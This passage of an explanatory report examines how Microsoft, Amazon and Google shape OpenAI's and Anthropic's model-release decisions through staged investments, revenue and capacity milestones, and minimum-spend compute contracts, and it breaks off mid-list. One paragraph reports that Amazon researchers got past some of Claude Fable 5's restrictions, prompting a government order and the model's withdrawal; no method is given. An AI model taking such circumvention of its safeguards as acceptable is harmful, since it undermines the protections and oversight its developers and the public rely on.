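# How Microsoft, Amazon and Google influence frontier AI labs' release decisions through compute and capital

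## How frontier labs came to depend on three cloud companies

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Both rent most of the computers they use, largely from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These three are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale. Each also owns shares in one or both labs, sells the labs' models to its own cloud customers, and builds competing models. A compute partner is a hyperscaler that supplies a lab with computing power and usually also invests in it or sells its models.

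A release decision is a lab's choice of whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available. The lab formally makes this choice, but it relies on a partner for chips, money and customers, and the partner may prefer an earlier launch, a later one, or one on its own cloud first. Leverage is the partner's ability to change the lab's decision by altering what the lab gains or loses from it. A partner can have leverage without asking for anything, which is a large part of why the subject is hard to study.

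### What the labs need, and who has it

Training a model means running large amounts of text, code and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers. Serving the finished model also takes chips, because each answer requires a new calculation, so the cost grows with the number of users. OpenAI ran short of computing capacity within weeks of launching ChatGPT in November 2022. By late January 2023 it had hit a ceiling of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The technology news site GeekWire found those figures in text messages between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, which were exhibits in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder.

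The sums have grown since. In its October 2026 prospectus for a stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Compute is its largest operating expense. It cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute and made an operating loss of $567 million. By then its compute commitments stood at $895.4 billion, about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

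Few companies can meet demand of this kind. Someone has to find the land, the electricity and the chips, and pay for all of it years before the revenue arrives. The hyperscalers already had large cloud businesses when the labs came looking, and they could offer more than buildings:

- Chips. They rent out graphics processors from Nvidia, and Amazon and Google also design their own AI chips, called Trainium and TPUs.
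- Cloud credits, which are investment or discount in the form of computing time instead of cash.
- Cash, in return for shares or for notes that convert into shares.
- Customers. Businesses that already buy cloud services can add a lab's model to the same account.

Labs also depend on the cloud companies for customers, which outsiders tend to underrate. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic signs the contracts with these customers itself and pays the cloud company a fee. A business that has promised to spend a set sum with Google Cloud can count purchases of OpenAI's models towards it, so it can buy them with money it already owes.

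AI labs cannot leave a cloud partner quickly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, used its legal powers to obtain non-public information about the Microsoft-OpenAI, Amazon-Anthropic and Google-Anthropic partnerships. In January 2025, its staff reported spending commitments of billions of dollars, contract terms that restricted work with other cloud companies, and potentially long migration times between one company's chips and another's. Anthropic has tried to make migration easier with software that moves work between four families of chips, which it says took years of investment to build.

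The partners also learn a great deal about the labs. An employee of one cloud company called this information a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its suppliers could use such insight in their own competitive strategies, and that in a shortage they might serve their own AI products first. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning shows only that Anthropic's lawyers thought the possibility worth disclosing and is no evidence that any supplier has done this.

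### From discounted servers to several partners per lab

Amazon was the first of the three companies to supply OpenAI with computing. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, among its donors. Under an early deal, it received $50 million of computing in exchange for committing $10 million. When the contract came up for renewal in 2016, Altman complained to Musk about Amazon's terms, above all its demands for marketing commitments, and took the business to Microsoft. OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026).

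OpenAI soon used up the discount. In August 2017 Altman asked Nadella for compute worth about $300 million at list prices, to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2 against top human teams. Microsoft's cloud executives judged this too expensive, and OpenAI went to Google for that project. The emails from those months already show two features of the later relationship: OpenAI could not pay for what it wanted to do, and Microsoft's Jason Zander feared that a disappointed OpenAI would leave for Amazon and produce "some big new innovation" there.

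Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, after its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, became worried about how far Google was ahead in training models. In return, Microsoft got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. It agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021, which neither company disclosed until 2023, and a further $10 billion in January 2023, bringing its total commitment to about $13 billion. For most of this period, Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier, its only large investor and the only cloud company through which it could sell.

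Anthropic has drawn investment from both Amazon and Google. Amazon began investing in 2023 and put in around $8 billion over several instalments, while Google built up a stake of roughly 14%, which is contractually capped at 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*).

OpenAI's exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft loosened in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft stopped being the exclusive provider and instead took a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it certain new cloud business before any rival, according to Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe*. By July, OpenAI listed Google Cloud as a supplier alongside Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI adds Google Cloud as supplier to meet AI compute demands* (2025). The two companies' October 2025 agreement removed Microsoft's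 right of first refusal, and six days after that deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS.

Microsoft and Amazon then each agreed to invest in the lab that the other had backed. In November 2025 Microsoft pledged up to $5 billion to Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a $50 billion investment from Amazon, $35 billion of it conditional. Amazon had paid in full by the end of July, for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology stopped being exclusive in April 2026. The next day Amazon announced that it would host OpenAI's models, and in October Google Cloud began to add them too, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are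 Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

All three partners have rival models. Google has Gemini, Amazon has Nova, and Microsoft's own teams had built frontier models by June 2026, as Sweezy (2026) described in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. The relationships in late 2026 were as follows.

| Partner and lab | Invests | Supplies compute | Resells the lab's models | Competes with |
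|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13bn by 2023; 27% stake at October 2025 | Azure, since 2016 | On Azure | In-house frontier models |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50bn in 2026, for roughly 5% | AWS, including Trainium chips | On Bedrock, its model marketplace | Nova |
| Google and OpenAI | No stake reported | Google Cloud, since 2025 | On Google Cloud, announced October 2026 | Gemini |
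| Amazon and Anthropic | $18bn by October 2026, by EconoTimes' count | AWS, including Trainium chips | On Bedrock | Nova |
| Google and Anthropic | Roughly 14%; up to $40bn more pledged in April 2026 | Google Cloud, including TPUs | On Vertex AI, its model marketplace | Gemini |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5bn, pledged in November 2025 | Azure | On Azure | In-house frontier models |

Having several partners makes a lab less dependent on any one of them, but does much less to reduce its dependence on the three cloud companies together. Anthropic owes them at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are also seeking capacity elsewhere, and between May and October 2026 Anthropic agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX. The cloud companies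 have also come to depend on the labs. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

### The steps of a release decision

"Releasing a model" sounds like one act. It is closer to six, and a partner's means of affecting the outcome differ at each.

1. Training finishes. The date depends on how many chips the lab has and when they arrive. A partner that delivers capacity late, or keeps it for its own models, delays everything afterwards.
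2. Safety tests. Staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities and for ways around the safeguards. A partner with early access can run tests of its own. Microsoft also had a formal place at this step through the Deployment Safety Board, which it and OpenAI set up in 2021 to review powerful models before release.
3. Internal approval. Executives, and sometimes the board, weigh the test results against the reasons for launching. Money that depends on revenue or growth counts here, and so does a call from an investor.
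4. Limited access. The lab gives the model to a small group of outsiders. A partner can ask to be in the group, and can report back problems or enthusiasm.
5. General release. The lab opens the model to the public, and needs enough serving capacity on the day. Its partners' data centres set the limit.
6. Release through partners. The model appears in a partner's cloud marketplace or inside the partner's own products. Here the partner makes part of the decision itself, because it controls its own launch date. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's products go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they require.

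OpenAI board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley testified that they had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch and learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Altman described it as a research preview of existing technology. If a lab's managers do not consider a launch a major release, the approval step can be minimal, which leaves the board and partners with no obvious moment to object.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to trusted partners. Days later the US government, citing national security, ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. According to Sherwood News's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the order was prompted by conversations between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and government officials, after Amazon's researchers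 got past some of Fable 5's restrictions. If the account is right, a major investor in Anthropic helped to get its model withdrawn without using any contractual right. The case also suggests that partners do not always want wider or faster release.

### Four kinds of influence

A partner can influence a lab's release decisions in several ways. It can pay out an investment in stages, sell compute on terms that make delay expensive, or be slow to supply that compute. It can hold licences and revenue shares, launch the lab's model in its own product first, use a veto or a right of consultation, or offer jobs to the lab's staff. It can also call the lab directly. Each of these methods exerts one of four kinds of pressure, and people who argue about whether "Microsoft controls OpenAI" are often talking about different kinds.

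Microsoft acquired something like a right to forbid certain OpenAI decisions in 2019. An internal OpenAI memo from that June described approval rights over "Major Decisions", and Microsoft had an effective veto because it had contributed 85% of the investors' money. The examples that GeekWire reported include changes to the company's structure, payouts to investors, and mergers, but not product launches. Anthropic's partners have less control. They mainly hold a class of stock with no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and an independent trust has the authority to elect most of the board.

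The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same question for OpenAI. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had a "high degree" of material influence but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, according to MLex's *Microsoft-OpenAI relationship detailed in text of UK watchdog's merger analysis* (2025). Decisions about when to launch a product would ordinarily count as commercial policy, so this is fairly good evidence that Microsoft had no general power to order releases, but it is little help in judging weaker forms of influence. The CMA conceded that there was no "bright line" between influence and control, as quoted by CIO Dive.

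With a conditional payment, the partner promises money if the lab reaches a milestone, and the lab decides how to reach it. In 2022 Altman told OpenAI's employees that Nadella and Scott wanted to see $100 million in revenue before the next investment, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a senior executive at the company. That target could affect which products OpenAI released and when, even if Microsoft specified neither.

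A lab that must pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it has a constant incentive to put paying customers on it, even without a new promise or conversation. This incentive may well be strong, but it is hard to distinguish from any company's ordinary wish to sell what it has made and from the fear that a competitor will launch first.

Anticipation is the lab's guess at what its partner wants. In February 2021, during negotiations over new money, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we ...". In January 2023, Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman gave a date, said it was flexible and asked whether Nadella had a preference. A supplier's polite question like this isn't binding, but it can matter more than a contract clause because of the lab's expectations about the next contract or delivery of chips.

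### Why some of this is public and most of it is not

Formal rights are the easiest to find because they are written into contracts, which the law sometimes requires companies to disclose. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, but US rules allow a company to redact terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists among the omissions the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the units of capacity tied to Amazon's. An outsider can therefore learn that a payment has a condition but not how demanding it is, which they would need to know to judge whether a lab had rushed a model's release to meet it. The CMA also cut passages from its published decision at the companies' request.

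The partners' own filings disclose less than one might hope. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed that year. It found eighteen relationships, only four of which were named in both the prospectus and the partner's filings. Standing incentives appear in these filings as figures each quarter, but not as events, so it is always an inference that a large bill led to an early launch.

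Cloud companies' requests, and labs' anticipation of what those companies want, are recorded in private messages, which rarely become public unless somebody sues or a regulator demands them. The public can read Altman's texts to Nadella because Musk sued OpenAI. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautioned that they were a partial record, selected to support Musk's case. The FTC's staff saw internal documents from all three partnerships they studied, but published quotations without naming the companies, and Commissioner Ferguson warned that the study was quick and narrow. What the public knows about Anthropic comes mainly from its prospectus and its partners' filings. Nobody has published a comparable set of messages between its executives and Amazon's or Google's, so the lack of a documented request from either company is weak evidence that nobody made one.

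## Funding paid in stages when milestones are met

Investors rarely give a young company all the money it will need at once. Usually they invest in rounds, and the two sides negotiate new terms and a new price for each. Sometimes they instead agree at the start on the total and on what must happen before each part is paid. Each part is called a tranche, and the condition for paying it is a milestone, such as reaching a revenue target or listing on a stock market.

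Paying in stages limits the investor's losses, because it can withhold the remaining money if the company does badly. By then it also knows much more than it did when it signed. The arrangement gives the company's managers a reason to work on whatever the milestone measures. A cloud company also has little reason to pay before its data centres are ready, because the lab will spend much of the money on that company's own computers. But the lab must order chips years ahead, counting on money that may never arrive.

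### How a revenue target can reward an early launch

A revenue target can reward a lab for launching a model early, even though no public milestone in the labs' deals mentions a model launch. Suppose a lab must earn $1.2 billion in a calendar year to receive its next tranche. Its existing models bring in $80 million a month, or $960 million a year, and a new model would add $40 million a month. If the lab launches the new model on July 1, it earns $1.2 billion. If it spends two more months on safety tests and launches on September 1, it earns $1.12 billion and misses the target. The lab therefore has a financial reason to launch in July, though the investor never asked it to and may not know the model exists.

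A revenue milestone puts pressure on a lab's release date only when the lab needs sales from the new model to reach the target and can still reach it. If existing sales were $110 million a month, the lab would pass $1.2 billion without the new model and could test it for as long as it liked. If they were $50 million a month, the lab would miss the target even if it launched the model on January 1, so the target would give it no reason to hurry.

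One can put a rough price on this. The cost of delay is the fall in the chance of meeting the milestone, multiplied by the part of the tranche that the lab could not replace elsewhere:

cost of delay = (p₁ − p₂) × (T − R)

Here p₁ is the chance of meeting the milestone if the lab launches now, p₂ is the chance if it waits, T is the size of the tranche, and R is the amount the lab could raise elsewhere on similar terms.

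Suppose that the tranche is $20 billion and that delaying the release would lower the lab's chance of receiving it from 80% to 60%. If no other investor would step in, the delay costs the lab an average of 0.2 × $20 billion, or $4 billion. If the lab could replace three quarters of the money, only $5 billion is at stake, and the average cost falls to $1 billion. These figures leave out the value of the extra testing and the sales lost by launching later, which the lab would lose with or without a tranche.

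The amount a lab could raise elsewhere has probably changed more than any other term in the expression since 2022, when OpenAI had only one large investor.

### OpenAI's $100 million target in 2022

Microsoft at first invested in OpenAI in separate rounds rather than promising a large sum in tranches, and OpenAI kept needing the next round. During negotiations in February 2021, Altman told Microsoft in an email that OpenAI was happy to "move significantly from the term sheet". GeekWire found the email among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit.

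By 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing an investment of as much as $10 billion. Lawyers later questioned Mira Murati, then OpenAI's vice-president of applied AI and partnerships, about her notes from that year in a pretrial deposition. According to the transcript, she had written that the goal people at OpenAI cited most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach that goal to justify the next investment. Murati testified that she recalled Altman telling her that reaching it mattered for continued funding from Microsoft.

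OpenAI expanded its sales team and built up its business with large companies. It began negotiating the new investment with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, while still building ChatGPT. It launched ChatGPT on November 30, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in late January 2023.

The size of the investment at stake helps explain how a fairly modest sales target could come to dominate a research company. With up to $10 billion depending on $100 million of revenue, each dollar of sales was tied to as much as $100 of investment. Suppose falling short would have cut the chance of the investment by only ten percentage points, and nobody else would have supplied the money. The expected loss would still have been $1 billion, ten times the sales target. Microsoft also had a reason to care about OpenAI's sales. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, had pointed out in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft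 would profit mainly from Azure, not from its capped return on the investment.

Murati's account is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because she wrote the notes at the time and later testified under oath. It is weaker evidence about Microsoft's, because she was recording Altman's account of what Nadella and Scott had said, and a chief executive who wants his staff to sell more has some reason to make an investor's condition sound firm. GeekWire did not report any contract containing the target, or whether OpenAI met it.

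The target probably did not prompt the launch of ChatGPT, which was free, used a lot of computing, and appeared with one month left in the year, so it could hardly have added much to revenue in 2022. OpenAI introduced a paid version only in February 2023, after Nadella had asked about its timing and a week after Microsoft had invested. If the target hurried any release, it was more likely that of a product OpenAI was already selling to businesses, but GeekWire's account does not link the target to the release date of any such product. The testimony establishes that a partner's expected payment changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but not that it changed when they released any particular model.

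### What the 2026 deals require

In 2026 the conditions were in written contracts and the sums were much larger. The position in late November was as follows.

| Investment | Paid at the start | Promised for later | Condition for the later money | Later money paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in OpenAI | $15bn | $35bn | A redacted event, or a stock-market listing | All of it, by the end of July |
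| Amazon in Anthropic | $5bn | Up to $20bn | Compute-capacity milestones for the remaining $15bn | $5bn |
| Google in Anthropic | $10bn | Up to $30bn | Revenue targets and conditions in compute agreements | About $10bn at Anthropic's listing, and probably $10bn before it |

**Amazon and OpenAI.** GeekWire reported from securities filings that Amazon agreed in February to buy $15 billion of OpenAI preferred stock by March 31 and about $35 billion later. Amazon would have to buy the rest if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred or if OpenAI went public. It would have five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event, but the public version of the contract redacts the definition of that term. If OpenAI went public, payment would be due four weeks after OpenAI gave notice of a confidential filing or five business days after the public filing, whichever was later. Amazon's obligation would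 lapse on December 31, 2028.

The $35 billion also depended on a separate commercial contract, the Joint Collaboration Agreement, which the companies signed the same day. If that agreement ended, Amazon's commitment to provide the money would end too. OpenAI therefore had reason to maintain the wider partnership, which included using Amazon's chips and building customised models for Amazon's applications. The agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a late product would have counted as a breach.

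The Verge and others guessed that the hidden event was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of reasoning. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals that end when AGI arrives. GeekWire took this as a sign that the guess was wrong, though a payment triggered by AGI is different from a deal that ends there. According to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, the Financial Times later described the condition as a major technological breakthrough. If that is accurate, the milestone rewarded OpenAI for building a capability, and OpenAI might have been able to meet it without a public release.

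A stock market listing creates a more mixed incentive. Strong sales and a popular new model help a company sell its shares, so its managers may want to launch a model before the listing. But they also have an unusually good reason to avoid an embarrassing failure around that time.

Amazon paid without waiting for either event, since the contract let it buy the remaining shares whenever it chose. Its July 31 quarterly filing lists payments of $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion after the second quarter ended, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. These add up to the full $50 billion, consistent with press reports that Amazon had completed the investment.

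Why it chose to do so is less certain. People familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April, as 张 reported. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon partnership. Amazon made its first payment towards the $35 billion in the same quarter as the renegotiation, which is consistent with this account. If this account is right, the condition that mattered in practice was Amazon's freedom to do business with OpenAI, which OpenAI met by changing a contract rather than launching a model.

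**Google and Anthropic.** Fortune (2026) reported that Google had committed $10 billion at once and a further $30 billion if Anthropic met certain milestones. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, gives details from Anthropic's October prospectus. Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement from March. Anthropic could ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030 if it satisfied conditions in some of its compute agreements with third parties and met targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. It had drawn none of this money by June 30.

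Google's outstanding promise probably fell from $30 billion to $20 billion because Google put $10 billion into Anthropic's Series H, the company's large funding round in May. When the round closed, Fortune (2026) reported that about $15 billion of it was money hyperscalers had already committed. Amazon put in $5 billion of that, and Google may have supplied the other $10 billion.

Anthropic's stock-market listing then reduced Google's remaining conditional financing again. Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares in a private sale at the listing price, and any purchase would reduce that financing by the same amount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that Google had not yet used the option as of the amended prospectus of November 2. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that Google, Microsoft and five other companies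 had together bought about $26.0 billion of shares in the private sale. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of these, leaving $10 billion of conditional financing. Google exercised its option because Anthropic was listing its shares, so this payment did not depend on Anthropic meeting a revenue target.

**Amazon and Anthropic.** In April Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more over time. EconoTimes reported that Amazon's second-quarter filing shows two $5 billion purchases, one of Series G shares and one of Series H shares, with $15 billion still available after the second. According to Zinner, Anthropic can draw the rest $5 billion at a time as it meets milestones for compute capacity under the companies' commercial agreements.

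A capacity milestone gives a lab less reason to launch a model than a revenue target does. It rewards Anthropic for taking on more of Amazon's computers, and progress towards it presumably depends on how fast Amazon can build them. A new model would help Anthropic use the added computers, but as far as the public terms show, it could receive all $15 billion without releasing one.

### How much the milestones matter

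Outsiders do not know most of the values in the expression for the cost of delay. Anthropic redacted the figures behind its milestones, and the public version of Amazon's contract with OpenAI omits both the funding event and the grounds on which Amazon could have withdrawn. Without the full contracts, outsiders cannot tell how close either lab has come to missing out on a payment.

Google's targets may not have been demanding. Anthropic told investors that it had historically exceeded them. It signed the agreement in March 2026, and its sales rose from about $4.7 billion that quarter to $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Unless the two companies had planned for sales to more than triple within six months, Anthropic has probably passed the early targets easily. Later ones may be harder, since the agreement runs until 2030.

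A short delay also has little effect on a target based on the previous twelve months. If a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month and Anthropic held it back for one month, the twelve-month total would fall by $500 million. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, so the loss would be under 2% of the total and would matter only if the company were already very close to the target.

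Missing a target might not cancel the payment either. Google has the right to defer money tied to the revenue targets, which suggests that Anthropic could sometimes receive it late. In that case, Anthropic would lose roughly what it costs to borrow the money in the meantime. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, charges 9% a year on notes that cover the rent, according to Rijo. At that rate, borrowing $10 billion for three months would cost about $225 million, which is less than Anthropic earned every two days in the third quarter.

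#### Revenue without a new model

A lab has other ways to reach a revenue target. OpenAI's documented response in 2022 was to build up its sales operation. A lab can also raise prices, or buy more computing power to serve customers it has been turning away. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue rose by almost half. Better models were probably part of the reason, but the size of that spending suggests that Anthropic evidently expected to sell more of what it already had.

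A lab can try to meet a funding target by hiring salespeople or buying more computing capacity instead of releasing a model, which weakens the link between a tranche and a launch date. But hiring salespeople takes months, and capacity may not be for sale. If a lab is slightly behind its target near the end of the period and has a finished model waiting for approval, releasing it may be the only remaining way to meet the target in time.

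#### The price of the shares

A lab gives up shares in return for each tranche of investment, so what it loses by missing a milestone depends on the share price. If the contract fixes that price at an old valuation and other investors would now pay much more, the lab may be better off without the tranche.

Anthropic was in something like this position in April. Amazon invested the first $5 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, while other investors were offering valuations above $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). At $800 billion, the same shares would have raised about $11.4 billion. Anthropic presumably accepted the lower price because the deal also included computing capacity, or because the two sides had agreed on the price earlier. February's funding round had also valued Anthropic at $350 billion, before counting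 the new money.

Amazon's older instalments look even more expensive for Anthropic in hindsight. Amazon holds notes from 2023 to 2025 with $6.2 billion outstanding, which convert into a fixed number of shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, put that number at 1.84 billion, worth about $152.8 billion at the listing price of $83. Amazon is paying roughly $3.40 a share. Anthropic needed the money and could not have known what the shares would be worth, but no lab would now rush out a model to sell more stock on those terms.

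The objection about old valuations applies to the money Amazon paid at signing, but much less to later tranches. Amazon's second $5 billion of 2026 bought shares in the Series H round, which valued Anthropic at $965 billion and priced its shares at $58.90, adjusted for a later split, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Google paid $83 a share in November, the same as the public, in a listing that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Google and the other companies that bought shares privately had promised a sum in dollars, so they received fewer shares when the price came in above the expected range. It is hard to tell whether the objection applies to the remaining $25 billion from Google and Amazon, because Anthropic redacted several of the conversion prices.

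Amazon's later purchase of OpenAI shares came to $34,999,999,447.98 because the share price did not divide evenly into $35 billion. So the two companies had fixed that price in February, when OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before the new money. By the time Amazon finished paying, OpenAI's valuation was about $852 billion, close to the $840 billion reached by adding the round's $110 billion to the February figure. Amazon could have bought at the agreed price at any time, so if OpenAI's value had soared, Amazon would have wanted the shares with or without a milestone. The milestones protected OpenAI mainly if its value fell or Amazon lost interest, because then only a binding obligation would have made Amazon pay.

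#### Replacing the money

When a partner pays the current market price, the lab can usually find someone else who will pay it too. Anthropic expected to raise about $117 billion after fees from its listing and the private sale. The $25 billion still available from Google and Amazon is about a fifth of that, and less than 3% of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. In the expression, R is now close to T, and the cost of delay through this channel is probably small.

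Part of Amazon's money may be an exception. The agreement limits Amazon's stake to 12% unless Amazon waives the cap, and any financing that cannot convert into shares because of the cap stays with Anthropic as an interest-free note. Amazon's older notes have already reached the limit, so a further draw could well take this form. Interest-free loans are not easy to replace, since borrowing $15 billion at Broadcom's 9% would cost $1.35 billion a year. But this part of the money depends on compute capacity, so it gives Anthropic more reason to expand on Amazon's cloud than to launch a model early.

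OpenAI was more exposed in the spring of 2026. The $35 billion that Amazon had yet to pay was nearly a third of the $110 billion round, and OpenAI was losing money. SoftBank and Nvidia had each just put in $30 billion, so OpenAI had other investors, but it had recently asked them for a great deal. That exposure ended in July, when Amazon made its last payment.

Money to replace a missed milestone payment is least reliable when a lab most needs it. If a lab misses a revenue target, every other investor sees the same disappointing sales. In a bad year for the whole industry, a lab is less likely to meet its milestone and other investors have less to offer, while a listed company can raise new money only by selling shares at a lower price. Google's remaining $10 billion hardly matters to Anthropic at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but Anthropic can draw on it until the end of 2030, and it might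 matter much more in a year when few others were willing to invest.

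## Compute contracts, minimum spending and scarce capacity

The labs spend much of the money they raise on computing, under contracts that can run for many years after that money is spent. In April 2026, Amazon paid $5 billion for Anthropic shares, and the two companies signed a spending agreement that runs until April 2036.

### How contracts tie a lab to a supplier

Cloud credits tie a lab to a hyperscaler less tightly than other arrangements do. A hyperscaler that invests $100 million in credits gives the lab computing time with a list price of $100 million, which might cost only $60 million to provide if the machines would otherwise be idle. The lab cannot spend the credits with a rival, and every other cloud looks expensive while they last, so the lab's engineers build their systems on the investor's machines. Credits cost the hyperscaler more when capacity is short, because it must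 turn away a paying customer to honour them.

A large discount has much the same effect until it runs out. OpenAI soon used up its 2016 discount on Azure, and when Microsoft balked at OpenAI's next request, OpenAI took the project to Google. At that size, a lab could still go elsewhere if it disliked an offer.

Under an exclusive contract, a lab can't turn to another provider when its own runs short. From 2019, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to rent from anyone else, so any shortage at Microsoft was also a shortage at OpenAI. Microsoft made an exception for Oracle in June 2024, and later gave up exclusivity and then its right of first refusal.

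Under a minimum-spend commitment, the lab promises to pay at least a set sum whether or not it uses the capacity. The contract may include a true-up, a payment that covers any shortfall. A lab that promised $16 billion and used $12 billion of computing would pay the remaining $4 billion. Suppliers want these promises because they must buy chips and put up buildings before the lab pays. In return, the lab gets a claim on capacity and a better price. Rijo reported that Anthropic told investors the short-term compute it bought in the third quarter of 2026 "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts.

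### How invested money returns as cloud revenue

When a supplier invests in its customer, some of the money comes back to it. Alongside Amazon's $5 billion investment in April, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Anthropic can use the $5 billion to pay its AWS bill, in which case Amazon records the money as cloud revenue and still owns the shares.

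Critics call this circular spending and worry that it makes demand for computing look stronger than it is. Amazon has to pay to run the machines, so it cannot keep all the money as profit. If it kept 30 cents of each dollar after costs, it would earn $1.5 billion from the $5 billion, and the shares would in effect have cost it $3.5 billion.

Investment covers only a small part of a lab's compute bill, though. According to EconoTimes, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October, and Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with AWS. Even if Anthropic spent all of Amazon's money on that contract, it would need at least another $92 billion from customers or other investors. An investment can pay for the early years of a contract, but most of the rest has to come from sales.

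Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is more plainly circular. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay rent on chips leased from Broadcom. The 9% interest is added to the loan balance and compounds instead of being paid in cash as it accrues, according to Rijo. A $10 billion loan would grow to about $15.4 billion over five years. Anthropic therefore needs less revenue now and more later, which weakens any immediate reason to rush a model release.

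### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments show in unusual detail what a frontier lab owes. In November 2026, Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to the three hyperscalers were as follows.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | If Anthropic uses less | When Anthropic can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn | It pays the difference | Serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
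| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn | It pays the difference | Serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7bn | It still owes the minimum | The same kind of breach by Microsoft, or, tranche by tranche, capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

Sean calculated the yearly averages, and the actual payments may vary from year to year. The true-ups with Google and Amazon are also subject to adjustments and exceptions, as Zinner noted. But Anthropic cannot leave any of the three contracts just because it needs less computing or has found a cheaper supplier.

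These minimums come to $276.2 billion, less than a third of everything Anthropic has signed. Published totals for the whole vary widely, because people have counted different things on different dates:

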